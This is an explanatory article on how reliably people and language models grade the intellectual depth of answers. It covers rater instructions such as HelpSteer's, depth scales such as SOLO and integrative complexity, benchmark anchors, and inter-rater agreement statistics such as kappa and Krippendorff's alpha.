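# Grading the Intellectual Depth of Answers: How Reliable Human and Model Graders Are

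## What it means to grade the depth of an answer

Grading the depth of an answer means judging how much understanding of a subject the answer shows, or how much its author needed to write it. Teachers and journal referees have long made such judgements. AI developers now collect them in bulk, from people and from language models, to train and compare their systems. Depth is harder to check than correctness because there is no answer key for it.

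Take the question of why salt melts the ice on a road. A short answer in plain words could run:

> Where ice touches water, some molecules are always leaving the ice while others freeze onto it. At 0 °C the two rates are equal. Salt dissolves in the water but not in the ice, so fewer water molecules freeze onto the ice while just as many leave, and the ice shrinks.

A longer and more technical one could run:

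> The application of sodium chloride to a frozen carriageway induces cryoscopic depression, a colligative phenomenon whereby an ionic solute lowers the equilibrium temperature of the solid–liquid phase transition. Under ambient conditions at which the crystalline phase would ordinarily remain thermodynamically stable, the system therefore undergoes a transition to the liquid phase, resulting in the effective removal of ice from the road surface.

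Without the vocabulary, the technical answer comes to this: salted ice melts at temperatures where plain ice would stay frozen. That was the question.

A grader needs some chemistry to rank the two answers. The grader has to know that "cryoscopic depression" is a chemist's name for the thing to explain, not a cause of it. The grader should also know that "colligative" refers to something real (the effect depends on how many particles dissolve, and hardly on what they are), though the answer makes no use of it. The grader also has to know whether the plain mechanism is true. "Salt gives off heat as it dissolves, and the heat melts the ice" is just as short and has the same structure, but it is false, since table salt takes up a little heat as it dissolves. A rule like "prefer the plain answer" is therefore not enough.

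Psychologists have run experiments on pairs much like this one. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings from 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. One item was the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated the finding, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half the explanations also included an irrelevant sentence about the brain. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20. The gap is small, about as large as the variation from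 one item to another. Some participants with years in academia gave the restatements a 2 or a 3.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews earlier experiments which found that people prefer explanations that give the phenomenon a label that explains nothing. "Cryoscopic depression" is such a label for anyone who doesn't know the term. Labels like this are part of surface sophistication, meaning the features that make an answer look expert whether or not it is: length, technical vocabulary, long sentences, formatting, and a confident tone.

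### Who asks for depth scores

Much of the demand for grading depth comes from people who train language models. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 contract workers in the United States score 37,120 language model answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity and "complexity", which the paper describes as intellectual depth. The team trained one model to predict the scores, then used it to help train another to write answers at whatever level of each attribute a user sets. In most of their tests they set complexity to the maximum, so anything the workers mistook for depth would have shaped the model's answers.

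The other major use of depth grades is in benchmarks, particularly those for "deep research" agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had three experts rate 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and used the average ratings to check its automatic metrics. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) had eight domain experts grade investment reports on four qualities, including analytical depth. It then compared three language models with the experts and chose GPT-5, which matched them best, as the main grader for later experiments. That choice was based on expert grades for only eight companies, with four reports on each.

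Examiners have asked for depth for much longer. College Board's *AP English Language and Composition 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025), for an exam that American high school students take for college credit, reserve one of each essay's six points for "sophistication of thought". Students can earn it by exploring tensions across their sources or setting out the limits of an argument, but not by writing complicated sentences that add nothing to the argument.

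Peer reviewers usually judge depth only as part of overall quality, and that overall judgement can decide whether work is published or wins a prize. The survey in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) is typical. In it, 48 experts and 174 junior researchers placed short pitches for research ideas in one of four tiers, from "Top" to "Fair", and gave no separate mark for depth.

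### Who does the grading

A grader is any person or model that scores or compares answers. The cheapest human graders are crowd workers, whom companies hire to rate many answers on many subjects. On most subjects, a crowd worker is a novice, with no training in the field. Wang and colleagues used roughly this kind of worker. They screened workers for English proficiency and ended the training with a test on 35 sample answers.

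Above the novice level, it helps to distinguish near-experts, who have trained in the field, from deep experts, who work on the very question asked. Job titles can hide this difference. Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the everyday concepts of one subfield are often foreign to mathematicians in another, and that most of the audience at an average colloquium gets little out of it. By that account, a professor of mathematics is a near-expert on most mathematics. The survey of research ideas may reflect the same problem, since its experts rated their familiarity with the domain at 3.15 out of 5 on average, only slightly above the juniors' 2.81. One remedy is to choose experts for each report. For *DEER* (2025), another benchmark of long reports, the developers had each of 45 reports graded by two experts whose knowledge matched the report.

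Two kinds of grader are automated. One is the model grader, a language model prompted to score or compare answers (the literature calls it an "LLM judge"). *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring "explanatory depth" from 0.0 to 4.0. Its criteria are thoroughness, examples, step-by-step reasoning, context and educational value. The plain answer about salt would probably lose marks under these criteria for being brief.

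A reward model, by contrast, learns to score from human ratings or choices, usually so that developers can train another model on its scores. Similarly, the scoring model behind HelpSteer is a language model with an added component that outputs one number per attribute, and it learned to score from human marks. A developer can change what a model grader treats as depth by rewriting the prompt, but changing it in a reward model requires new ratings, because the model learned its standard from the old ones.

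### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same grader or a different one repeats the grading. Validity is how well the scores measure what their users take them to measure. Both ideas come from measurement in psychology and education, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to model graders.

The two ideas correspond to two kinds of error. Random error comes from things like tiredness or a slip of attention, and averaging many graders' scores reduces it. Systematic error is a bias that the graders share. Averaging doesn't remove it, so with more graders the average score varies less but is still wrong.

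Suppose two graders who know no chemistry compare a hundred pairs of answers like the pair about salt, and each picks the answer with more unfamiliar words. They agree on every pair, and agree again when they repeat the exercise a month later. If the technical answer is the empty one in every pair, both graders are wrong every time, even though any measure of agreement would put them at or near its maximum.

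Real graders are not this bad, but measurements show a similar problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a thermometer stuck on one reading is perfectly stable. They tested seven model graders on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, using two kinds of small edit to the claims. Some edits changed only the style and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed how much was being claimed, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins", and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators, not a model, decided the direction of each of these changes. With all the graders set to a comparable level of stability, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits to substance. The figures don't carry over to grading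 depth, because overclaiming is a different quality, but these graders would have passed a test of stability alone.

Human votes can hide the same problem. The same team built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two competing answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot comparisons. A grader with no grasp of the content could therefore match people about two times in three. This doesn't prove that form swayed the voters, since better answers may also tend to look different.

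Graders must therefore agree on a depth score, and the score must actually measure depth. Published figures mostly address agreement. For instance, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 200 research reports that three experts had scored for insight and three other qualities, with 68.44% agreement. That figure doesn't show whether the experts were responding to insight or to something that usually comes with it.

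### What depth is not

Helpfulness depends on what the reader needs. A road manager deciding whether to send out the salt lorries at −25 °C needs to know that ordinary salt won't work at that temperature, but doesn't need the molecular explanation. In the HelpSteer data, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.24 with complexity ratings. The raters' instructions for complexity dealt largely with vocabulary, so the true link between depth and helpfulness could be stronger or weaker.

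Readability is how easily a reader gets through the text. Wang and colleagues came close to treating depth as its opposite when they measured the complexity of their finished model's answers with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a formula that uses only the length of words and sentences. The technical answer about salt scores higher on that formula than the plain one. Other designs separate readability from depth. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) had a model grader score clarity and insight separately. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), a study that rates how people make sense of their experience, told raters to look at how a response organises that experience and to disregard verbal sophistication.

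The depth of an answer is different from the difficulty of the question. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand is hard, but a correct answer shows more patience than understanding. The same question can also get answers of different depth. A child can answer "What is gravity?" at some level. With complexity set low, the HelpSteer team's model described gravity as a force that pulls everything together and keeps the planets in orbit. With complexity set high, it added that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime caused by mass or energy.

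People most often confuse depth with correctness, and the four-colour theorem shows how they differ. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. One possible answer to why this is true is that a computer checked 1,834 configurations and all of them worked. That correctly describes the main step in Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof, but it is shallow because it gives the reader no idea why four colours should be enough. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about whether it was right and arose because mathematicians still wanted to understand.

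Alfred Kempe's 1879 answer to the four-colour problem was deep but wrong. Kempe looked at chains of regions that alternate between two colours, and saw that swapping the colours along a chain can free a colour for a region that has none left. The argument fails in one case, and Brent (2021) recounts in *Some instructive mathematical errors* that nobody noticed for 11 years. Kempe's idea is still enough to prove that five colours suffice, and Appel and Haken used it in their proof that four do. By contrast, nothing is left of the false answer about salt giving off heat once the mistake is removed.

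The difference between a correct answer and a deep one now matters in practice because AI systems are solving major open problems in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners hold that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is conceptual understanding and insight. The proxy was good enough while solutions to famous problems nearly always brought new ideas, but the signatories think it no longer is.

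Excellent graders can judge depth well and still miss an error. In 1888 Henri Poincaré submitted an essay on the motion of three bodies under gravity to a prize competition. The committee, which included the leading mathematicians Charles Hermite and Karl Weierstrass, called it "deep and original" and gave him the prize. Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor preparing the essay for print, then asked about passages he found hard to follow. Poincaré eventually admitted that his proof of the stability of the solar system was invalid, and the journal had to recall the printed copies. The committee was still right about the essay's depth, because while correcting it Poincaré discovered what is now known as chaos.

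## Defining depth and writing the scale

Graders need a written definition of depth, but the instructions they receive can differ from the definition in the paper that proposes it. This happened with HelpSteer, a set of scored answers that NVIDIA released in 2023. Wang and colleagues published their definition, their instructions to raters and their formula for checking the finished model, and the three measure different things.

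### From expertise to word length

Wang and colleagues call a response complex if writing it took deep expertise in the subject, and simple if "anyone with basic language competency" could have written it. This is close to the ordinary meaning of depth. They wanted to measure complexity because people tend to trust experts more. But people who can't check an answer may also trust someone who only sounds like an expert.

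The instructions are mostly about language. Raters placed each response between "simple, easy to understand vocabulary and sentence structure that children can understand" and "sophisticated language with enhanced vocabulary". Level 0 is language that children can follow, level 1 requires some elementary or middle schooling, and level 2 requires a high school education. Levels 3 and 4 return to expertise. Level 3 is for a response that a student majoring in the subject could have written but an average adult outside the field could not, and level 4 is for one that an expert could have written. Because an expert could have written almost any response, including the plain answer about salt, a rater has to use the rest of the description, which mentions technical vocabulary and elevated language, to tell a 4 from a 3.

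The instructions also included scored examples. In one, three responses summarise a short passage in the prompt about blue light and eye damage. The first only copies the opening sentence and scores 1 for complexity. The other two score 3 and 2, although both just condense the passage. Anyone who could read the passage could have written either response, so by the definition neither deserves a 3.

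To check the trained model, Wang and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a formula from a 1975 study of reading material for US Navy personnel:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result corresponds to a US school grade. It doesn't depend on meaning, so shuffling the words within every sentence leaves it unchanged. The plain answer about salt scores at about grade 8, and the technical one at about grade 22, ten grades past the end of high school.

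When Wang and colleagues turned up the model's complexity setting, the average grade of its answers rose from 8.49 to 9.10. Adding about one and a half words to each sentence would have raised the grade by the same amount. When they trained the model without the complexity ratings, the grade fell from 8.66 to 8.02, so the model had learned something about word or sentence length from those ratings. When they left out the correctness ratings instead, the grade rose from 8.66 to 8.99, while the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.561 to 0.547. Wang and colleagues warned that models could learn to write complex-sounding answers with little basis in fact.

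The model answered "What is gravity?" twice, once with complexity set low and once with it set high. The formula gives the printed text of the first answer a grade level of about 7 and the second about 10.

The high-complexity answer contains more physics, but it puts Newton's account (a force between objects) next to Einstein's (curved spacetime) without connecting them. The simple answer, by contrast, uses one cause to explain two things that look unrelated, the orbits of the planets and the tides. Whoever wrote the high-complexity answer must have heard of general relativity but may not have understood it.

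Technical vocabulary is still some evidence of depth, because experts often need precise terms. But raters who followed these instructions scored the vocabulary instead of the depth, so they would have had to give the technical answer about salt a 4.

### Scales that score structure

Decades earlier, psychologists and education researchers had built scales for rating the quality of thinking in a text. Three of these scales are based on how the ideas in an answer fit together, and in principle vocabulary doesn't affect the score.

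John Biggs and Kevin Collis set out the first in *Evaluating the Quality of Learning* (1982) and called it SOLO, for "structure of the observed learning outcome". The grader asks how many relevant points an answer uses and whether it connects them. SOLO has five levels, shown here with answers to the question about salt.

| Level | What the answer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestructural | Misses the point or repeats the question | "Salt melts ice because it is a de-icer." |
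| Unistructural | Uses one relevant point | "Salty water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water." |
| Multistructural | Uses several relevant points but leaves them unconnected | "Salty water freezes at a lower temperature. Salt dissolves in water but not in ice. Molecules are always moving between the two." |
| Relational | Connects the points into one explanation | The plain answer from the opening section |
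| Extended abstract | Carries the explanation over to cases outside the question | The plain answer, plus: "Anything that dissolves in water but not in ice does the same, so sugar would also work." |

The step from multistructural to relational matters most for depth. A list of true facts is multistructural however long it is. The grader needs to know the subject to tell which points are relevant and whether a connection between them is real or merely asserted with a "therefore". Biggs and Collis applied the levels to answers rather than students, since the same student may give a relational answer in history and a unistructural one in mathematics.

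Integrative complexity comes from political psychology, where Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock used it to score the messages that governments exchanged during international crises. It has two parts. Differentiation means recognising more than one dimension or legitimate view of an issue. Integration means saying how those dimensions or views relate. Coders usually score a paragraph at a time, from 1 to 7.

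Suppose the issue is whether a town should salt its roads. "Salt saves lives, so the town should use it" scores 1 because it has no differentiation. "Salt prevents crashes, but it also rusts cars and harms roadside trees" scores 3 because it has differentiation but no integration. An answer scores 5 if it also relates the benefit to the harm, for example by arguing that the town should salt only hills and junctions because each extra tonne prevents fewer crashes than the last but does as much damage. A 7 requires a broader principle that organises several such relations. Coders use 2, 4 and 6 when the next step is only implicit.

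The score deliberately does not measure whether the writer is right. In 1994, Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson applied the scale to American political writing about slavery from before the Civil War. The most complex writing came from politicians in the middle, who would tolerate slavery in some places to hold the Union together. Abolitionists and outright defenders of slavery scored lower.

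Michael Commons and colleagues developed hierarchical complexity, which starts by ordering tasks. One task is of a higher order than another if it is defined in terms of lower-order actions and organises them in a way that isn't arbitrary. Adding and multiplying are actions of the same order. Working out 3 × (9 + 2) as 3 × 9 + 3 × 2 is one order higher because it requires coordinating the two according to a rule. Doing a sum and then an unrelated multiplication is a longer task, but of the same order as either one alone.

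The orders most relevant to adult writing are the formal, the systematic and the metasystematic. Formal reasoning relates two variables, as in "the more salt, the lower the freezing point". Systematic reasoning coordinates several such relations, and metasystematic reasoning compares whole systems. Theo Dawson turned the idea into a method for scoring texts, in which trained analysts look at how abstract the concepts are and how the argument organises them.

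SOLO levels are relative to the question, so a schoolchild's good explanation of melting ice and a physicist's derivation of the same effect could both be relational. Hierarchical complexity has the advantage that it is meant to place both on one scale. But an analyst can easily mistake abstract words for abstract concepts. A writer who uses "equilibrium temperature" may understand the high-order idea or may be repeating a memorised phrase, and the analyst often can't tell which from a single sentence.

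### One pair of answers on three scales

The two answers about salt show how much the choice of scale matters. The scores below come from applying the published rules, but a trained coder might assign some different scores. The Flesch–Kincaid grades are for comparison.

| Scale | Plain answer | Technical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 8 | 22 |
| HelpSteer rater instructions (0 to 4) | 1 or 2 | 4 |
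| SOLO (five levels) | Relational | Prestructural or unistructural |
| Integrative complexity (1 to 7) | 1, or 5 on a loose reading | 1 |

Under HelpSteer's instructions, the technical answer scores much higher than the plain one. A middle school student could follow the plain answer, except perhaps for the word "molecules", so it gets a 1 or a 2. The technical answer uses "cryoscopic depression" and "colligative", which are the kind of vocabulary that level 4 describes.

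SOLO reverses the order, placing the plain answer above the technical one. The plain answer connects three facts into a reason for the ice to shrink: molecules move both ways between ice and water, the two flows balance at 0 °C, and salt stays out of the ice. The technical answer's level depends on how the grader interprets "salt lowers the freezing point." Biggs and Collis put answers that merely restate the question at the bottom, so a grader who thinks the sentence is a restatement will call the answer prestructural. Many school mark schemes would accept the same sentence as the explanation, which makes it one relevant point and the answer unistructural. The scale doesn't determine which interpretation is right, so someone has to decide beforehand what an answer to the question must explain.

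Integrative complexity hardly distinguishes the two answers. Each gives a single account and considers no alternative, so both score a 1. A coder could give the plain answer a 5 by treating melting and freezing as two dimensions and their balance as integration, but that stretches a scale made for opinions and decisions. A third answer would score about a 5 without explaining why ice melts: "Salt keeps roads open, but it damages cars and plants, so towns should save it for the most dangerous stretches." The scale suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, as does the "sophistication" point in the College Board's essay guidelines.

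SOLO is the best of the three for explanations, but a false explanation can still meet its structural criteria. "Salt gives off heat as it dissolves, and the heat melts the ice" is false, but by structure alone it is also relational because it connects two points into one explanation.

### How report benchmarks word depth

Most benchmarks for long research reports define depth in their own way. *DREAM* (2026) groups the criteria of several benchmarks under common headings in a table. Under "analytical depth" it lists "insightfulness", "insight" and "analysis depth", each from a different benchmark, and its own measure, "reasoning quality".

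Many of these definitions combine depth with something else. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, insight covers both analytical depth and the novelty of viewpoints. Two graders could both follow this definition and still give the same report very different scores if it is deep but not new, like a good textbook explanation, or new but shallow. *CogGen* (2026) instructs graders, under "Content Depth and Insight", not to treat a long report of surface facts as deep. But the criterion also requires complete coverage and even depth across the sections, so a report with one brilliant section and several thin ones would lose marks for depth.

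*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) splits depth across two criteria. It defines insightfulness as deep understanding, fresh viewpoints and well-reasoned arguments, but the prompt for its model grader puts depth of analysis under comprehensiveness, and the insightfulness score comes from a criterion called "Material Integration and Originality". A report gets a 4 on that criterion for independent insights with "almost no material patchwork", and a 1 if it mainly lists material from its sources. A grader can check for this on the page by looking for copied passages. But the criterion measures how much the writer reworked the sources, and someone can rework sources thoroughly without understanding them.

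An anchor is the description attached to a point on a scale, and many anchors for depth are circular. *DR³-Eval* (2026) has a ten-point scale for "Depth & Quality of Analysis". The lowest anchor, for a 1 or a 2, is "Completely superficial, no real analysis, just lists facts". An 8 is "Good depth with multiple factors explored, shows some sophisticated reasoning (RARE)", and a 10 is "Perfect analysis with groundbreaking insights and comprehensive understanding (ALMOST NEVER)". The lowest anchor gives the grader something to look for, a list of facts, but the higher ones require the grader to know already what depth and sophistication are. The words in capitals specify only how often to give the score, which depends on the batch of reports rather than the one being graded.

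The rest of that prompt contains instructions to use the full range and not to cluster scores. It also includes a suggestion to deduct half a point to one point for minor issues, although it allows only whole numbers. For the five reports whose scores the paper prints, the model grader used only two of its ten points for depth, giving four reports 70 and one 60 when converted to a scale of 100. The average of two human experts' scores ranged from 59 to 74 across these reports, so they may have been similar in depth.

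The wording in *TVIR* (2026) is more useful. One item it scores under "Analytical Depth & Breadth" is causal explanation, meaning whether a report goes beyond what happened to explain why and how, and whether it specifies the conditions under which a cause has its effect. A loose list of factors doesn't count. This is close to SOLO's distinction between multistructural and relational answers, and two graders could compare their judgments by pointing to specific sentences.

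In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes surveys of scientific literature for AI research agents. They started from what these readers need, arguing that such agents already have broad general knowledge and gain most from detail they lack. Their depth score is the average of four ratings from 1 to 10, for critical analysis, novelty, specificity and future directions. The anchors for specificity run from "entirely generic statements" to close examination of "implementation logic, code mechanisms, and detailed system behavior". These anchors suit a survey of machine learning methods, but the test topics also included trauma therapy and the gut microbiome, where there may be no code to examine. A grader who took the top anchor literally could hardly give surveys on those topics the highest rating.

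Because a single fixed scale will always fit some subjects badly, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write separate "Insight/Depth" criteria for every task and give each criterion a weight. The model then scored each report alongside a reference report, because in early trials it had given nearly all reports high marks when scoring them one at a time. The final score is the report's total divided by the sum of the two reports' totals, so a report as good as the reference gets 50%. The references came from Google's Gemini research agent, which was also one of the systems being tested.

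*DEER* objects that such criteria may miss what experts care about, and that scores based on different criteria are hard to compare across tasks. It uses a fixed list of 101 items for all reports. The list has no separate heading for depth, but 35 of the items assess the quality of a report's content, including its depth, logic and rigour. The other 66 check whether required parts are present. For each task, an expert also wrote guidance on what a good report must contain.

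One of these tasks is a report on value iteration, a method for finding the best policy in a decision problem by improving an estimate step by step. The guidance has twelve points. Among other things, the report should prove that each step shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor, use this to derive how fast the method converges, and construct a case in which that guarantee fails. None of the points mentions sophistication, but a writer who didn't understand value iteration would have great trouble meeting them.

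### What a usable definition needs

The value-iteration guidance gives examples of observable signs of depth. Such signs work best when they name the specific content an answer should contain. A general sign such as "uses causal reasoning" is easy to fake. The technical answer about salt, for example, uses "induces", "therefore" and "resulting in" without giving a mechanism. For that question, a grader could instead check whether the answer identifies something that salt changes at the surface of the ice, whether that change explains the melting, and whether a reader could infer from it that sugar would do the same. An expert has to write such signs for each question, which is expensive, so anyone scoring thousands of answers on unrelated subjects will have to use general signs and accept less consistent grading.

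The signs also have to allow for answers the expert didn't think of. A chemist could explain the melting with entropy and never mention the rates at which molecules leave and join the ice. That answer may be deeper than the plain one about rates, but it would fail a checklist that required them. It would pass if the sign were worded as "identifies something that salt changes."

Anchors need examples, because words like "profound" and "nuanced" mean different things to different graders. The most useful examples are answers whose style doesn't match their depth. If every low example is short and plain and every high one is long and technical, graders can match the example scores by judging style alone. The two salt answers would make a good training pair for this reason. *DEER* provides some evidence for anchors in general. It compared its ten-point scale, which describes five bands of scores,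 with a ten-point scale without descriptions and a five-point scale with them. Scores on the described ten-point scale agreed best with those of experts, although the experts were judging overall quality and not depth alone.

The top of the scale also has to be hard to reach. Yang and colleagues rescored their own system and an older one on the older system's five-point scales for coverage, structure and relevance, and both got full marks on all three. The scales had worked for weaker models but no longer showed any difference between these two systems. A depth scale whose top anchor is "explains the mechanism" would have the same problem as models improve, so it needs higher anchors or periodic replacement.

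The definition must also specify how to score an answer that is deep but wrong. *DR³-Eval* and the framework of Fan and colleagues sensibly score factual accuracy separately, but their depth anchors don't cover an impressive argument that rests on a mistake. If graders mark it down heavily, the depth score becomes a second correctness score. If they ignore the mistake, the false answer about heat scores as well as a true explanation.

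One workable rule is to mark correctness separately and to score for depth only what would remain after someone corrected the error. By this rule, Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem would score high for depth and the heat answer would score zero.

The rule depends on a grader who can find the error and tell which parts of the answer still hold. Before anyone noticed the gap in Kempe's proof, a grader would have given it full marks for correctness as well. Graders who can't tell whether a mechanism is true therefore need a way to record that, such as a "cannot judge" option, because a score in the middle of the scale would look the same as a confident judgment that the answer is mediocre.

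## Measuring how far graders agree

The first test of a written scale is whether two people who use it separately give the same answers the same scores. Some scores will match by luck, so counting matches is not enough. Two people who label answers "deep" or "not deep" by tossing coins will agree on about half of them.

### Agreement beyond luck

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the usual correction in 1960. His coefficient, kappa, is

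kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of answers to which both graders gave the same label. Chance agreement is the share that would match if each grader assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. It is calculated by multiplying the two graders' rates for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if observed agreement equals chance agreement, and negative if observed agreement is lower.

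Suppose two graders label 100 answers as deep or not deep and agree on 90. In the other ten, each grader calls five answers deep that the other calls not deep. Kappa still depends on how the 90 agreements divide between deep and not deep.

| | Mixed batch | Lopsided batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "deep" | 45 | 88 |
| Both say "not deep" | 45 | 2 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Each grader's rate of "deep" | 50% | 93% |
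| Chance agreement | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the lopsided batch, two people who each labeled a random 93% of the answers "deep" would agree on about 87 of the 100. The actual graders agreed on 90. They agreed poorly on the rare label. Each called seven answers "not deep", but only two answers got that label from both.

High agreement can still be lower than chance would produce. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes two graders who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of the answers by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

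Lopsided batches are common in practice. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court works through such cases in four steps, covering whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether its aim was legitimate and whether it was necessary. Three senior law students marked whether each step was present in each of 60 analyses. Any two students gave the same mark 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. (This was Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders.)

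Raina and colleagues correctly attribute the low figure to nearly every step being present, which means that chance alone would produce most of the agreement. The low figure is still informative, though. The published numbers imply that only 13 of the students' 720 marks were "absent", and that the three students never all marked the same step absent. When one student marked a step absent, another did so only about 15% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the model usually includes the steps, but very weak evidence that the students could spot a missing one.

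*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of peer review at a German journal, argues that kappa makes reviewers look less reliable than they are. It recommends replacing kappa with a coefficient by Kilem Gwet or with measures by Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein.

Gwet's coefficient has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average rate of "deep". For the lopsided batch, this is 0.13, which makes the coefficient 0.89, higher than the 0.80 for the mixed batch. The coefficient is poorly suited to grading depth, because someone who called every answer deep without reading it would score 0.92 against a grader who called 93% of them deep. Their kappa would be 0, which better reflects their failure to distinguish between answers.

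Cicchetti and Feinstein's approach is more useful because it gives agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "deep" is twice the number of answers both graders called "deep", divided by the total number of "deep" labels they gave. In the lopsided batch, agreement is 95% for "deep" and 29% for "not deep", while in the mixed batch it is 90% for both. The German reviewers similarly agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection, a difference that no single coefficient would have shown.

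### Scores on a scale

Most depth scales have more than two levels. A 3 and a 4 are then nearly the same judgement, and a 0 and a 4 are opposites, but plain kappa counts both pairs simply as disagreements. Quadratic-weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of levels, and oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got level i from one grader and level j from the other. The share expected by chance, eᵢⱼ, is one grader's rate for level i times the other's rate for level j. The weight w is 0 when the scores match and 1 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

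The (k − 1)² cancels out, so the top of the fraction is the average squared gap between the two graders' scores. The bottom is the average squared gap after randomly shuffling one grader's scores among the answers.

An ordinary correlation is a weaker test because it ignores differences in strictness. If one grader gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 and the other gives them 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, but weighted kappa is 0.25. The difference in strictness is harmless for ranking answers, but it matters a lot if a developer keeps only the answers that score 3 or more.

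Cohen's kappa was made for two graders who both score every answer. Krippendorff's alpha is better suited to large projects, which usually have many graders who each see a small part of the material. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement comes from comparing scores for the same answer, and expected disagreement from comparing scores drawn from the whole pool. Alpha therefore works with any number of graders and with missing scores. The researcher can also choose how to measure the distance between scores, for example by treating all mismatches alike or by squaring the difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer alpha for these reasons.

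Researchers often use an intraclass correlation when they plan to average numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. A value of 0.30 means that the other 70% comes from differences between graders scoring the same answer, including each grader's own inconsistency. Some versions ignore constant differences in strictness and others count them as error, so researchers should name the version they used.

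Alpha is as sensitive to lopsided labels as kappa. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six model graders gave the same verdicts on chatbot answers and on translations of those answers. When judging whether the chatbot had refused requests such as those for financial advice, two graders each gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00, because almost every verdict was "no". A third grader gave the same verdict every time, so its alpha is undefined because the formula divides by the expected disagreement, which is zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report raw agreement next to alpha and treat a grader as consistent only where both are high.

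A common convention sets the threshold for good agreement at 0.8. Whether a lower figure is good enough depends on what the scores are for and how many of them go into each average.

### What filtering does to the figures

The original HelpSteer dataset had one rater per answer, so nobody could measure how far its raters agreed about complexity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), made this possible by having at least three people score each answer. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the same five attributes from 0 to 4, with guidelines based mainly on the old ones. If the first three helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more people scored it too. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of them must have needed the extra two.

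The quadratic-weighted kappa was as follows at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Complexity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 0.293 | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.342 | 0.169 |
| After improvements | 0.416 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.387 |
| After the final filter | 0.427 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.428 |

Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa over alpha because any two of their annotators had usually graded few of the same answers. That is an odd reason, since alpha is suited to data with so little overlap. The choice probably made little difference to the numbers, because alpha based on squared differences between grades is usually close to quadratic-weighted kappa in a large sample.

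The "improvements" included clarifying how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. The team also kept only the three raters who agreed most. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the company that supplied the annotators removed work by anyone it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. A final filter dropped both answers to a prompt if the helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, about half of all annotations were removed.

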